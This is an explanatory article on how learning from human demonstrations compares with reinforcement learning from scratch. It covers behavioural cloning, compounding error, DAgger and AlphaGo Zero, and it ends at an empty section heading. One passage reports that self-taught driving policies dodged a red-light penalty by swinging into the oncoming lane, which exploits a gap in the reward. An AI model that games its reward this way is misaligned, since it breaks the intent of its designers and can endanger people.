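# Learning from Human Demonstrations and Learning from Scratch: Capability, Data Needs and Predictability

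## What separates learning from demonstrations from learning from scratch?

Machines have two basic ways to learn a task that is hard to write down as rules. In imitation learning, the machine learns to copy people from records of them doing the task. In reinforcement learning (RL), it learns by trial and error, adjusting itself to get more reward, a number that measures how well it did. Both methods produce a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy is now usually a neural network. Most working systems combine the two methods, so much of the debate is about how much of each to use.

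When a car approaches a junction as another comes from the right, the situation, or "state", consists of the positions and speeds of both cars, the lanes, and any signs or lights. The policy picks a steering angle and an acceleration several times a second. A demonstration is a record of situations like this and what a human driver did in them. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, names driving as a typical candidate for imitation because people can demonstrate it but find it hard to program by hand. An engineer using imitation records themselves driving through many junctions, then trains a network to predict the driver's actions.

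An engineer who prefers RL doesn't need the driver. She writes a reward, such as points for reaching the far side and a deduction for crashing, and lets the car practise in a simulator. This is learning from scratch, or tabula rasa learning, if the policy starts from random behaviour and uses no human demonstrations at any stage. In self-play, a copy of the learner drives the second car. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving policies this way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 32 copies at a time in a 200-by-200-metre area.

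### The two objectives

Write π(a | s) for the probability that a policy π gives to action a in situation s. Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, treats the demonstrations as ordinary training data for a prediction problem. It looks for the policy that maximises

average of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs (s, a).

*LM-GRASP* (2026), a paper on job scheduling, uses the same formula with a minus sign, as a loss to minimise. The logarithm penalises confident mistakes. A policy that gave 90% probability to what the driver actually did scores −0.11 on that example, while one that gave it 1% scores −4.6. With enough data, the best policy matches the drivers' frequencies. If the recorded drivers waited at the junction nine times in ten and pulled out once, a perfect clone waits with probability 0.9 and pulls out with probability 0.1, whether pulling out was good judgement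 or a lapse of attention.

The RL objective, in the notation of Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, is the expected total reward over a task of H steps:

J(π) = E_π [ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H ].

Training on reward behaves differently, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that crossing the junction earns 1 point, waiting for the other car loses a tenth of a point for the delay, and pulling out ends in a crash one time in twenty. A crash earns nothing for crossing and carries a 10-point penalty. Waiting is then worth 0.9 and pulling out 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so the policy with the highest expected reward waits every time. If the crash penalty were half a point, pulling out would be worth 0.925, and the same training procedure would produce a car that pulls out every time. Sisask and colleagues use this dependence to vary driver behavior. They draw the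 collision penalty at random for each simulated vehicle, so that some drivers put avoiding crashes above everything else while others largely ignore them.

A less obvious difference is that cloning averages over the situations the demonstrator met, while RL averages over the situations the policy's own actions lead to. Once a clone starts to drive for itself, the situations it meets can differ from those it was trained on. This gap is called distribution shift.

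Cloning needs only examples. Foster and colleagues point out that showing a robot how to grasp something is simple, while writing a reward that produces grasping may be hard, and that imitation removes the need for exploration, which means trying actions whose value the learner does not yet know. RL needs somewhere to practise and a reward, which often comes late. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes the resulting "credit assignment" problem, in which the learner gets one result at the end of a long game of backgammon and has to work out which moves deserve the credit. RL also takes a great deal of experience. The two networks that Sisask and colleagues trained went through 57 and 630 years' worth of driving, which is only possible in a simulator.

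The formula alone doesn't quite tell you which method is in use. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go in 2017 without human games, learns to predict moves using the same logarithmic term as cloning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it trains. In each position, a tree search uses the current network to look ahead and produces better move probabilities than the network alone would. The network then trains to match those probabilities and to predict the winner, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on human games with practically the same loss function, using the human expert's move in place of the search's recommendation. The methods therefore differ more in the source of their training targets than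 in their mathematics. Cloning uses a fixed set of human decisions, while AlphaGo Zero uses a search that improves along with the network and is ultimately guided by who won the game.

### Between the extremes

The AlphaGo programs cover most of the range from cloning to learning from scratch. The comparison network used cloning alone. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, first by cloning human experts and then by RL. AlphaGo Master used nearly the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human data and hand-made input features. AlphaGo Zero started from random play.

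Missing from that series is RL that stays near human behaviour throughout. Here the developers first clone an anchor policy from human data and then train a second policy on reward, with a penalty for leaving the anchor. In a common form it maximises

J(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_anchor),

where KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two policies agree. A policy that always makes some manoeuvre to which the anchor gives 1% pays 4.6 for it each time, multiplied by β. With β at zero this is plain RL, and with a very large β the result is the clone again.

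Driving researchers have recently worked at several of these points. *SHRED* (2026) classes itself and Gigaflow, a large self-play system for traffic, as methods without demonstrations, unlike Human-Regularized PPO and *SPACeR* (2025), which tie self-play to a model of human driving. The reason, according to *SPACeR*, is that policies that only maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Part of the problem is that driving depends on conventions, which are choices among equally workable ways to coordinate, such as driving on the right. Copies of one policy can settle on any of these, including one that human drivers have never seen. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a policy that drives from images without any human trajectories, but still expects the most capable real-world policies to combine human data with self-play.

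Human data can also be used in training without being imitated. Some driving systems learn purely from reward but begin each practice run from a traffic scene logged on a real road. *SHRED* avoids this by generating every scene artificially. Imitation, in turn, doesn't require a human demonstrator. The image-based policy in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* imitates a self-taught teacher that has access to information the policy lacks.

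Language models are first trained by behavioural cloning on a very large scale. In pretraining, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The network is trained to maximise the log-probability of what the human author wrote next. Foster and colleagues use text generation as one of their test cases for imitation learning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example answers, is also behavioural cloning, but with fewer and more carefully chosen demonstrations.

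After that, developers often learn a reward from human judgements. People compare two answers to the same question, and a separate network learns to predict which one they will prefer. RL then trains the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly, usually with a KL penalty that keeps the model near its fine-tuned version. Human data now shapes the reward as well as the starting point. Bagnell describes a related, earlier idea from robotics called inverse optimal control, which searches for a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) under which a planner's behaviour resembles the expert's demonstrations. At the junction, that would mean inferring from a driver's waiting how much she minds a crash compared with a delay. The question of how much human data a system uses therefore has two parts, one about the policy and one about the reward.

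### What "from scratch" leaves in

AlphaGo Zero is the standard example of learning from scratch, and Silver and colleagues are careful about what they gave it:

- The rules of Go. The search uses them to find the legal moves, to work out the position that follows each one and to score finished games.
- A particular scoring system, Tromp-Taylor, because the usual human ways of scoring give no clear result when a game stops before the borders are settled.
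- The grid. The network takes the position as a 19 × 19 image.
- The symmetries of the game. The team added rotated and mirrored positions to the training data, and always presented the board from the side of the player to move.
- Tuned search settings. An automatic procedure chose them to maximise playing strength, with a network from a preliminary run. For the longer run of 40 days the team tuned them again, with the network from the three-day run.

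The AlphaGo Zero team leaves the tuned settings out of its list of domain knowledge, which is fair because no human games went into them, although they do come from an earlier round of training. The team also withheld a rule that every previous program had, against filling in one's own "eyes", the empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero had to learn for itself that doing so is usually a bad idea.

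The rules seem to me the most valuable item on the list, because they amount to a perfect simulator.

A car has nothing of the kind, so Sisask and colleagues had to give their self-taught drivers a detailed map with 436 km of lanes, a simulator and eight hand-written reward terms, such as reaching the next waypoint, keeping near the middle of the lane and not crossing a red line. They also had to correct the physics, because early policies took sharp curves at speeds that no real car could manage. Human knowledge went into the map, the simulator and the reward instead of into examples. The label "from scratch" needs even more care with language models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from 2025, learned from rewards, without example solutions, to write a long chain of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an answer), but it started from a model that had already imitated a vast amount of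 human writing.

### Early systems

One early checkers program learned both from scratch and from demonstrations. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that his program had learned, in eight to ten hours of machine time, to play better than he did. It played against itself as "Alpha", which adjusted its scoring formula after every move, and "Beta", which kept its formula for the whole game and took over Alpha's whenever Alpha won. Samuel refused to give it standard openings, but he supplied the 38 features of a position from which it chose 16. By 1967 he was also teaching it from books. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* describes how the program went through about 250,000 positions of master play and adjusted its evaluation towards the masters' moves. It processed 300 to 600 moves a minute this way, compared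 with roughly one a minute in actual games.

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) trained a small network on simulated pictures of roads to steer a van. Two years later, the network learned from a person at the wheel. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that this took under five minutes, after which the van drove itself at up to 20 miles per hour. Bagnell regards the project as the seminal work in imitation learning. TD-Gammon then gave the first close comparison between learning from demonstrations and learning from scratch. Tesauro had already built Neurogammon, a backgammon network that learned from expert games. TD-Gammon started with random weights and learned by playing both sides itself. After 200,000 games, a version that saw only the raw board was about as good as Neurogammon. TD-Gammon went well beyond Neurogammon only when it was also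 given Neurogammon's hand-made features.

### Three senses of "predictable"

Calling such a system predictable can mean that people can forecast its next action, that they can understand its reasons for that action, or that it will behave in new situations as it did in tests. A system can be predictable in one of these senses and much less so in the others. For instance, you know that a much stronger chess player chooses every move to win, but you still can't say what the next move will be.

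To forecast what a program will do, researchers often resort to measuring how closely it agrees with human experts. Samuel correlated his program's ranking of moves with the masters' moves, and Silver and colleagues counted how often the network's top-ranked move matched the one a professional had played. Because this measures similarity to people, it helps with forecasting only as far as people can forecast each other. Agreement also doesn't show why a move was chosen, and experts may not be able to explain it either. Samuel complained that the world's best checkers players he consulted were mostly unable to put their knowledge of the game into words.

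The behaviour of self-taught cars can be easier to explain from their rewards than to predict. Sisask and colleagues gave no reward for stopping at stop signs, because nearly all the stop lines on their map of Tartu mean "give way". When they tested the policies in CARLA, another driving simulator, they watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% there was nobody to give way to, in 24% the car yielded but stopped before or after the sign, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Most of this is understandable from the list of rewards. Some cars also got past a red light by swinging into the oncoming lane, because the penalised line ran only across the lane entering the junction. That can be explained from the list afterwards, but it would have been much harder to predict. On tight turns the policy sometimes stopped halfway with room to spare, and the team can only hypothesise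 that such turns were unlike anything on the training map.

Driving networks trained to copy people have the same problem. Pomerleau trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, when the ditch was on its left. Pomerleau examined the network's internal features and found that it had only weak detectors for the road and had been steering mostly by the ditch. A passenger on the outward trip could easily have predicted the steering but would probably have got the reason for it wrong, since the person it copied was presumably looking at the road.

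## Why does copying an expert fail, and how good can a copy get?

A clone can predict its teacher's actions almost perfectly on recorded drives and still go off the road when it steers for itself, because of what researchers call compounding error. Suppose it steers slightly too far left. The car drifts towards the verge, where the camera shows a view that rarely appears in the demonstrations because the human driver kept to the middle of the lane. The network is less accurate on unfamiliar views, so its next action is more likely to be wrong and may take the car somewhere even less familiar.

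Bagnell describes a linear predictor that steered a car in a video game from screenshots. Its error on new recordings was close to its error on the training data, so it had not simply memorised its examples. It still drove off the road, even with a very large training set.

### How fast errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Let ε be the share of decisions that the clone gets wrong in the situations the expert meets, and let each of the H steps of the task cost between 0 and 1. Then

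expected cost of the clone ≤ expected cost of the expert + H²ε.

Until its first mistake, the clone faces the same situations the expert would, so the chance that it makes a mistake anywhere in H steps is at most Hε. After that mistake, the demonstrations no longer constrain what it does, and it may incur the full cost of 1 on every remaining step, of which there are at most H. Multiplying Hε by H gives the bound.

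A clone performing a 100-step task might have a 1% chance of a mistake at each step and incur a cost of 1 for every step off course. If it can never undo a mistake, it is off course at step t with probability 1 − 0.99^t, which gives an expected cost of about 37 over the whole task. If it corrects every mistake immediately, the expected cost is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The bound allows a cost of 100 here, so it is loose, but the quadratic growth is real and is clearer when mistakes are rarer. At an error rate of 0.1%, doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps raises the expected cost without correction from 4.9 to 18.8, nearly fourfold. With immediate correction, it only doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2.

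The harm a mistake does therefore depends on how long its effects last. Bagnell suggests reading H as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can keep causing trouble, rather than as the number of decisions in the whole task. A three-hour drive on an empty motorway may have a short effective horizon if the clone can steer back to the middle of its lane.

### Asking the expert about the clone's own mistakes

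A good driver's demonstrations contain few examples of getting back to the middle of the lane. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to collect them, called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"). The developer first trains a clone on the expert's driving. The clone then drives, and for every situation it reaches, the expert gives the action she would have taken. Her answers go into the data set but don't steer the car. The developer retrains the clone on all the data collected so far and repeats the process as many times as necessary. If the clone drifts to the verge in one round, the training data for the next include the expert's actions for getting back.

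With enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

expected cost of the clone ≤ expected cost of the expert + uHε + a constant.

Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy in the situations that the successive clones reached, and u is the most loss that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the example with instant correction, u is 1 and the total loss grows in proportion to the length of the task. On a cliff road, u can be as large as H because even the expert can't recover once the car has gone over the edge. The guarantee is then no better than the one for cloning.

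Ross and colleagues tested this in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, with a person demonstrating the steering. Plain cloning didn't improve with more recorded laps, because the laps were similar and contained little about recovery. Bagnell puts its failures at three or four per lap. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, and after 15 rounds its driver never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's state. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its clone often got stuck against one, with no example of how to get away. DAgger's clones also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert then supplied the correct actions for those situations, and they learned to jump free.

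Bagnell reports that the same method taught a drone to fly between the trees of a dense forest almost as well as a human pilot. Many of its remaining crashes had another cause. The drone would dodge a tree, lose sight of it and fly into it sideways while avoiding the next one. More corrections can't help much with these crashes, because the controller lacks the memory it would need to follow them.

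DAgger requires an expert who stays available throughout training. In many applications that is expensive or impossible, and plain cloning has remained more common.

### When cloning avoids the quadratic penalty

Bagnell drew the lesson that "one cannot learn to drive a car simply by watching someone else do it". As a general statement this turned out to be too strong. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that cloning escapes the quadratic penalty under these conditions:

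- The training maximises log-probability, as most cloning now does, instead of counting wrong predictions.
- The network can represent the expert's policy exactly.
- The same weights serve at every step of the task, rather than a separate policy for each step.
- The total reward for the task lies between 0 and some number R.

For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, n demonstrations then give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

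J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The length H has vanished from the formula. If the only reward is a single point for finishing correctly, as with a maths problem, R is 1 and long tasks need no more demonstrations than short ones, provided the expert's policy is no more complicated. If every step can earn a point, R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to length rather than with its square.

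The older analysis counts mistakes per step, which hides how they are spread across drives. Two clones might both get 1% of decisions wrong when tested on the expert's 100-step drives. One makes its mistakes at random moments, so it departs from the expert on 63% of drives. The other matches the expert perfectly on 99 drives in 100 and gets every decision wrong on the remaining one. If each step is worth at most one point, this second clone loses at most one point per drive on average.

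Foster and colleagues bounded the chance that the clone and the expert disagree at any point in a drive. The log-probabilities of the steps add up to the log-probability of the whole drive, so training on them fits entire drives. The chance of a disagreement is also the same whether the expert or the clone drives while the other predicts, because the two drives are identical up to the first disagreement. A clone that nearly always agrees with the expert along the expert's route will therefore nearly always agree along its own.

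Under the same conditions, asking the expert questions during training brings no general improvement. Foster and colleagues constructed tasks in which any method, including DAgger, loses at least on the order of H/n. They also found that if the expert varies her actions and every step carries reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with H², even if the learner can question the expert.

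In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the experts were neural networks, and each clone had the same architecture as its expert. Making the task longer did not make the clones noticeably worse at controlling a simulated two-legged walker or playing the Atari game BeamRider. But in a task that required closing nested brackets in the right order, longer strings led to larger losses. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which has to be more complex to handle longer strings.

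### What the newer theory leaves of the old problem

The assumption that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly rarely holds when the expert is human. A driver may react to a siren or remember a cyclist passed ten seconds ago, and a network that sees only one camera image can't reproduce decisions that depend on either. In 2015, Bagnell called this kind of assumption generally far too strict. Without it, Foster and colleagues' analysis of simple cloning includes an error that is multiplied by both R and H and that no amount of data removes.

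*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested clones that could observe less than the expert they copied. Their losses grew strongly with the length of the task, while DAgger's grew less. Foster and colleagues had found little such growth in similar tasks when the learner's network matched the expert's, so the paper suggests that a mismatch between expert and learner may be a more basic cause of compounding error than a shortage of demonstrations.

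If so, interaction with the expert may help for a different reason from the one Ross and colleagues gave. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) argues that it allows a simpler learner to succeed. An expert may choose between two equally good routes by a complicated habit. A clone has to learn the habit, but a learner that estimates each action's value, meaning the reward that follows from it, only has to learn that the routes are equally good. Viano and colleagues prove that a learner able to represent these values can match the expert if it can query the expert while acting, and that recordings alone are not enough in general. Their algorithm beat cloning and DAgger in simulated control tasks, by the widest margin when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

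Robots add a further difficulty, because their actions are continuous. A chess program can choose exactly the expert's move, but a steering angle will always be off by some fraction of a degree. The chance of matching the expert exactly over a whole drive is therefore zero, so Foster and colleagues' argument does not apply. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the clone's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, far faster than quadratically. This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die away by themselves.

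The paper's proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and a learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is controlling. Actions that would keep one system steady would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but a poor imitation of either expert. In the paper's simulation of such a system, sending no commands produced larger errors than any of the learned policies at first, but smaller errors in the end.

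The result applies to clones that respond smoothly to the current situation and have at most a fixed amount of randomness, but roboticists often use other kinds. With action chunking, a robot predicts several actions at once and carries them out before it looks again. Simchowitz and colleagues found that executing four or eight actions at a time reduced the compounding of errors. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random start, also did better than ordinary cloning. They also prove that cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both chunking and the use of more varied demonstrations. For unstable systems, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings avoids exponential growth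 in error in the worst case.

These are worst cases, and compounding error plays a smaller role in experiments with robot policies. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examined how many actions a robot should carry out before looking again. Measures against compounding error changed the best number only modestly. It depended much more on whether the demonstrator had acted on the current situation alone or also on earlier events. Compounding error had a large influence when there were only 100 demonstrations, but beyond 200 the size of the data set made little difference.

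### Learning the wrong cue

A clone can also fail because it has learned to rely on something that accompanies the right action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the dashboard is visible to the camera, a network can predict braking very accurately from the light. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. A network trained with the dashboard covered has to learn from the road, and it drives better despite having less information. ALVINN had a similar problem when it learned to steer by the ditch beside the road.

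Ordinary tests tend to miss this fault. If a driver brakes for 50 time steps in a row, a network that relies on the light is right on 49 of them. It is wrong only on the first, when it needs to start braking for the pedestrian. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that low error on recorded data doesn't guarantee success at the task, and recommends also running the policy through the whole task. De Haan and colleagues produced the effect deliberately in Atari games by displaying the player's previous action on the screen. Clones trained with this display played much worse than those trained without it.

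More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, because the light predicts braking equally well in all of them. De Haan and colleagues instead trained a policy that could work with different subsets of its inputs, then used a few test runs or questions to the expert to find out which subset to trust. DAgger should also help, since it produces examples in which the light is off and the expert says to brake.

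### Can a copy beat its teacher?

All the guarantees for cloning are relative to the teacher, who may be far from perfect. An exact clone repeats the teacher's mistakes, so it can't perform better than the teacher.

A clone can do better if it always takes its most probable action. In the junction example, drivers waited nine times in ten, and waiting was worth 0.9 points and pulling out 0.45. A faithful clone scores 0.855 on average, the same as the drivers, while a clone that always takes its most probable action waits every time and scores 0.9. This helps here because the rarer action was the mistake. With the milder crash penalty, which made pulling out worth 0.925, always waiting would lower the average slightly, from 0.9025 to 0.9.

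Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained each network to predict moves in online games between players rated up to a set limit, then had it play at a low "temperature", which makes it choose its most probable move nearly every time. Networks trained on games between players rated up to 1,000 or 1,300 played at about 1,500. A network trained on players rated up to 1,500 made no comparable gain, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in its data.

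Suppose that in some position each weak player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of ten poor moves, each with a probability of 6%. Each player is more likely to choose a poor move than the best one, but the network learns the same percentages and so gives the best move by far the highest probability. Choosing the network's most probable move therefore works when the players' mistakes are scattered, but not when many players make the same mistake. If half of them fall for the same tempting capture, the network rates that capture most probable. The network also can't give a high probability to a strong move that hardly any of the players would have considered, which limits how much better than them it can play.

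Removing a teacher's mistakes can be much harder in long tasks. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that tries to match a good policy but sees only a noisy version of it, in which the expert does something else with probability η at each step. Once η exceeds roughly 1/H, where H is the number of steps in the task, the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially with H. With 10% noise and 100 steps, only about one recording in 38,000 contains no slip. If every slip leads somewhere different, the recordings hardly ever show the later stages of a clean run. This is compatible with the chess result, since the bound describes the worst case and a chess network can apply what it learned in one position to similar ones.

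If the learner can ask the noisy expert about situations the learner itself reaches, the number of rounds needed grows roughly with H² instead of exponentially. Sriraman and colleagues tested this with language models on school-level maths problems, using another model as the teacher and making its answers more random to add noise. Their version of learning by asking questions did far better than cloning when the teacher was noisy, and about as well when it was clean.

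### Recorded data with rewards

Offline RL learns from a log of past behaviour that also records rewards, without trying any actions itself. It estimates the value of each action as the reward received plus the estimated value of the situation that followed, and prefers actions with high values. *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?* (Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) explains when this works better than cloning the same data.

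The main example is a maze in which some recorded runs lead from A to a crossing E and others lead from E to D, but none goes from A to D. Offline RL can learn from the second group that E is valuable, pass that value back to the steps that lead there from A, and so find a route from A to D that isn't in the data. Cloning can't combine parts of different runs, and cloning only the best runs doesn't help because no run covers the whole route. On a standard set of simulated tasks, methods based on imitation did about as well as offline RL at walking, where the data included complete good runs, but far worse in mazes. The exception was a form of cloning that received the goal as an extra input, which also did well in the mazes.

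Offline RL can also learn from bad examples, because it uses recorded rewards to tell which actions ended badly and how badly, whereas cloning treats every recorded action as one to copy. When the data come from near-experts, this advantage largely disappears, and in the worst case no algorithm does better than cloning. Offline RL may still do better than cloning in tasks with many situations where rewards make a good action easy to identify.

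Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on seven Atari games with expert data. An offline method called conservative Q-learning was no better than cloning until they tuned it carefully, and then it was clearly better. It improved further when they replaced part of the expert data with the same amount of noisier play. Kumar and Levine had helped develop conservative Q-learning, so other users may find it harder to tune well enough to get this advantage. *Physical AI* cites contrary results, in which cloning human demonstrations solved robot tasks that the RL methods in the comparison could not.

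## Do self-taught systems end up stronger than systems taught by people?

A program that faithfully copies its teacher can't do much better than the teacher, but a program that learns without one won't necessarily do much better either. TD-Gammon needed hand-made features to become much stronger than its expert-trained predecessor. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any earlier Go program without such features.

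### How AlphaGo Zero trains itself

AlphaGo Zero uses a single network to turn a position s into two outputs, (p, v) = f_θ(s), where θ is the network's adjustable weights. The first, p, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The second, v, is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. Before every move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead mainly along promising lines. During training, Silver and colleagues set the search to 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

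Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. At every step it takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + k · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average win estimate for the positions reached so far through a, and P(a) is the probability that the network gave to a. N(a) is the number of earlier visits to a, N is the total number of visits to all the moves available at that point, and k is a constant. The search at first favors moves that the network rates highly, but it keeps favoring them only if the positions they lead to turn out well. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages along the path.

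Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%, but the positions reached through A average −0.2 and those reached through B average +0.3. If those averages stay constant, k is 1 and all other moves also average −0.2, then B gets about 1,500 of the 1,600 visits and A fewer than 50. The program converts these visit counts into probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picks moves in proportion to these probabilities to add variety. After that, it always plays the most visited move.

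At the end of the game, every position in it gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The squared term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. If the network estimated 0.4 for a position and then lost, this term is 1.96. The logarithmic term is the same as in behavioural cloning, except that the network imitates the search instead of a human expert. In the example, it pushes the probability of B from 10% towards 95%. The last term keeps the weights small, which discourages the network from memorising its games.

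The search is a better guide than the network alone because it has examined hundreds of the positions that follow from B, and wherever it reaches the end of a game, the rules determine who won. In the first round, the untrained network's estimates are noise, but each game still produces a winner, and from those results the network starts to learn to tell won positions from lost ones. The next search uses these better estimates to find better moves, which the network then learns. A move that the search needed 1,600 simulations to find in one round can be the network's first suggestion in a later one, and the search then looks further ahead from that move.

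By the end of AlphaGo Zero's longest run, its network could play almost as well without looking ahead as AlphaGo Fan, which ran its search on 176 graphics processors. Playing its most probable move, the network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 3,144 for AlphaGo Fan. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, so the network still had a great deal to learn from the search.

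Self-play can also cycle, with each version learning to beat the last but forgetting how to beat earlier ones. Silver and colleagues saw no sign of this. As a safeguard, they let a new network generate training games only after it had won more than 55% of 400 games against the previous best network.

### The comparison with human games

The most direct evidence on human data comes from a network that Silver and colleagues trained on amateur games from KGS, an online Go server, using the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero. It predicted 60.4% of the moves in games held back for testing, more than any previously published program. It also played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training, even though AlphaGo Zero's moves matched human moves less often.

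The self-taught network also predicted the winners of professional games better, with an error of 0.177 compared with 0.207 in the paper's results table, although one sentence in the text gives the reverse. Part of the reason may be that a network trained on a fixed collection of games can memorise who won each one. To prevent this, the team gave the winner-prediction term only a hundredth of its usual weight when training on human games. Self-play keeps producing new games, so memorisation is less of a danger.

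This is a fair test of self-play against copying because both systems had the same architecture. But the copied players were amateurs, and the system that copied them had no chance to improve on them by playing. A system that starts with human games and then learns from its own could do much better.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat an earlier version, AlphaGo Lee, by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Lee had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. The two programs played under the same two-hour time limits as the Lee Sedol match, with AlphaGo Zero running on 4 of Google's TPU chips and AlphaGo Lee on 48.

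Much of that margin probably came from better network design rather than from the absence of human data. AlphaGo Lee used an older kind of network, and Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same self-play games to measure the difference. Switching to the newer "residual" design added over 600 Elo points. Combining the separate networks for choosing moves and forecasting winners into one added about 600 more. Together, the two changes added more than the 1,119 points that separated AlphaGo Lee from AlphaGo Master, the next version.

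Master was much more similar to AlphaGo Zero, with the same architecture, learning algorithm and search. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Any of three differences could have held Master back: it started by learning from human games, it used hand-made features, and it used "rollouts", which are fast games played to the end to help judge a position.

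Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the program's strength to its freedom from the limits of human knowledge. The match against Master can't establish that this is the cause. To isolate the effect of human data, the team would have needed to train AlphaGo Zero twice, once from random weights and once from weights already trained to imitate human games, with everything else the same.

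Master's record is also evidence that RL can take a system far beyond the people it first copied. In January 2017, it beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. It is still unclear whether starting from human games left lasting flaws in its play or simply saved some training.

### Beyond Go

Go suits this kind of network unusually well, because its rules are the same all over the board and don't change when the board is rotated. Chess suits it less well, because pawns only move forwards and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. They used almost the same settings for all three games and dropped the rotated and mirrored training positions. They also dropped the 55% test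 for new networks, which turned out to be unnecessary.

AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL in games, says AlphaZero was the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong.

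AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish and Elmo, however, tested self-play against hand-written expertise, not against learning from human demonstrations. Stockfish scored positions using features that chess experts had designed, such as pawn structure and king safety, and searched 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000.

AlphaZero still relied on the rules to work out the positions in its search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced them with a learned model in a program called MuZero. One part of MuZero's network turns the position into an internal code. Another takes a code and a possible move and predicts the next code and any immediate reward. From each code, the network also estimates the best move and the eventual result. Training checks the predicted rewards, moves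 and results up to five moves ahead, but doesn't require the codes to describe the board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. The same algorithm set a new record across 57 Atari games, beating the previous best method in 42 of them. MuZero learned a substitute for the simulator to use in its search, but it still practised in the real simulator, which carried out its moves and provided the score and the legal moves in the current position.

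The learned model worked better in some games than in others. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) report that MuZero's strength at Go rose by more than 1,000 Elo points when its thinking time increased from 0.1 to 50 seconds per move, almost exactly as it would have with a perfect simulator. In Atari games, searching beyond about 100 simulations brought no further gain, and the 2019 paper suggests that the model was less accurate there.

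### Hidden information

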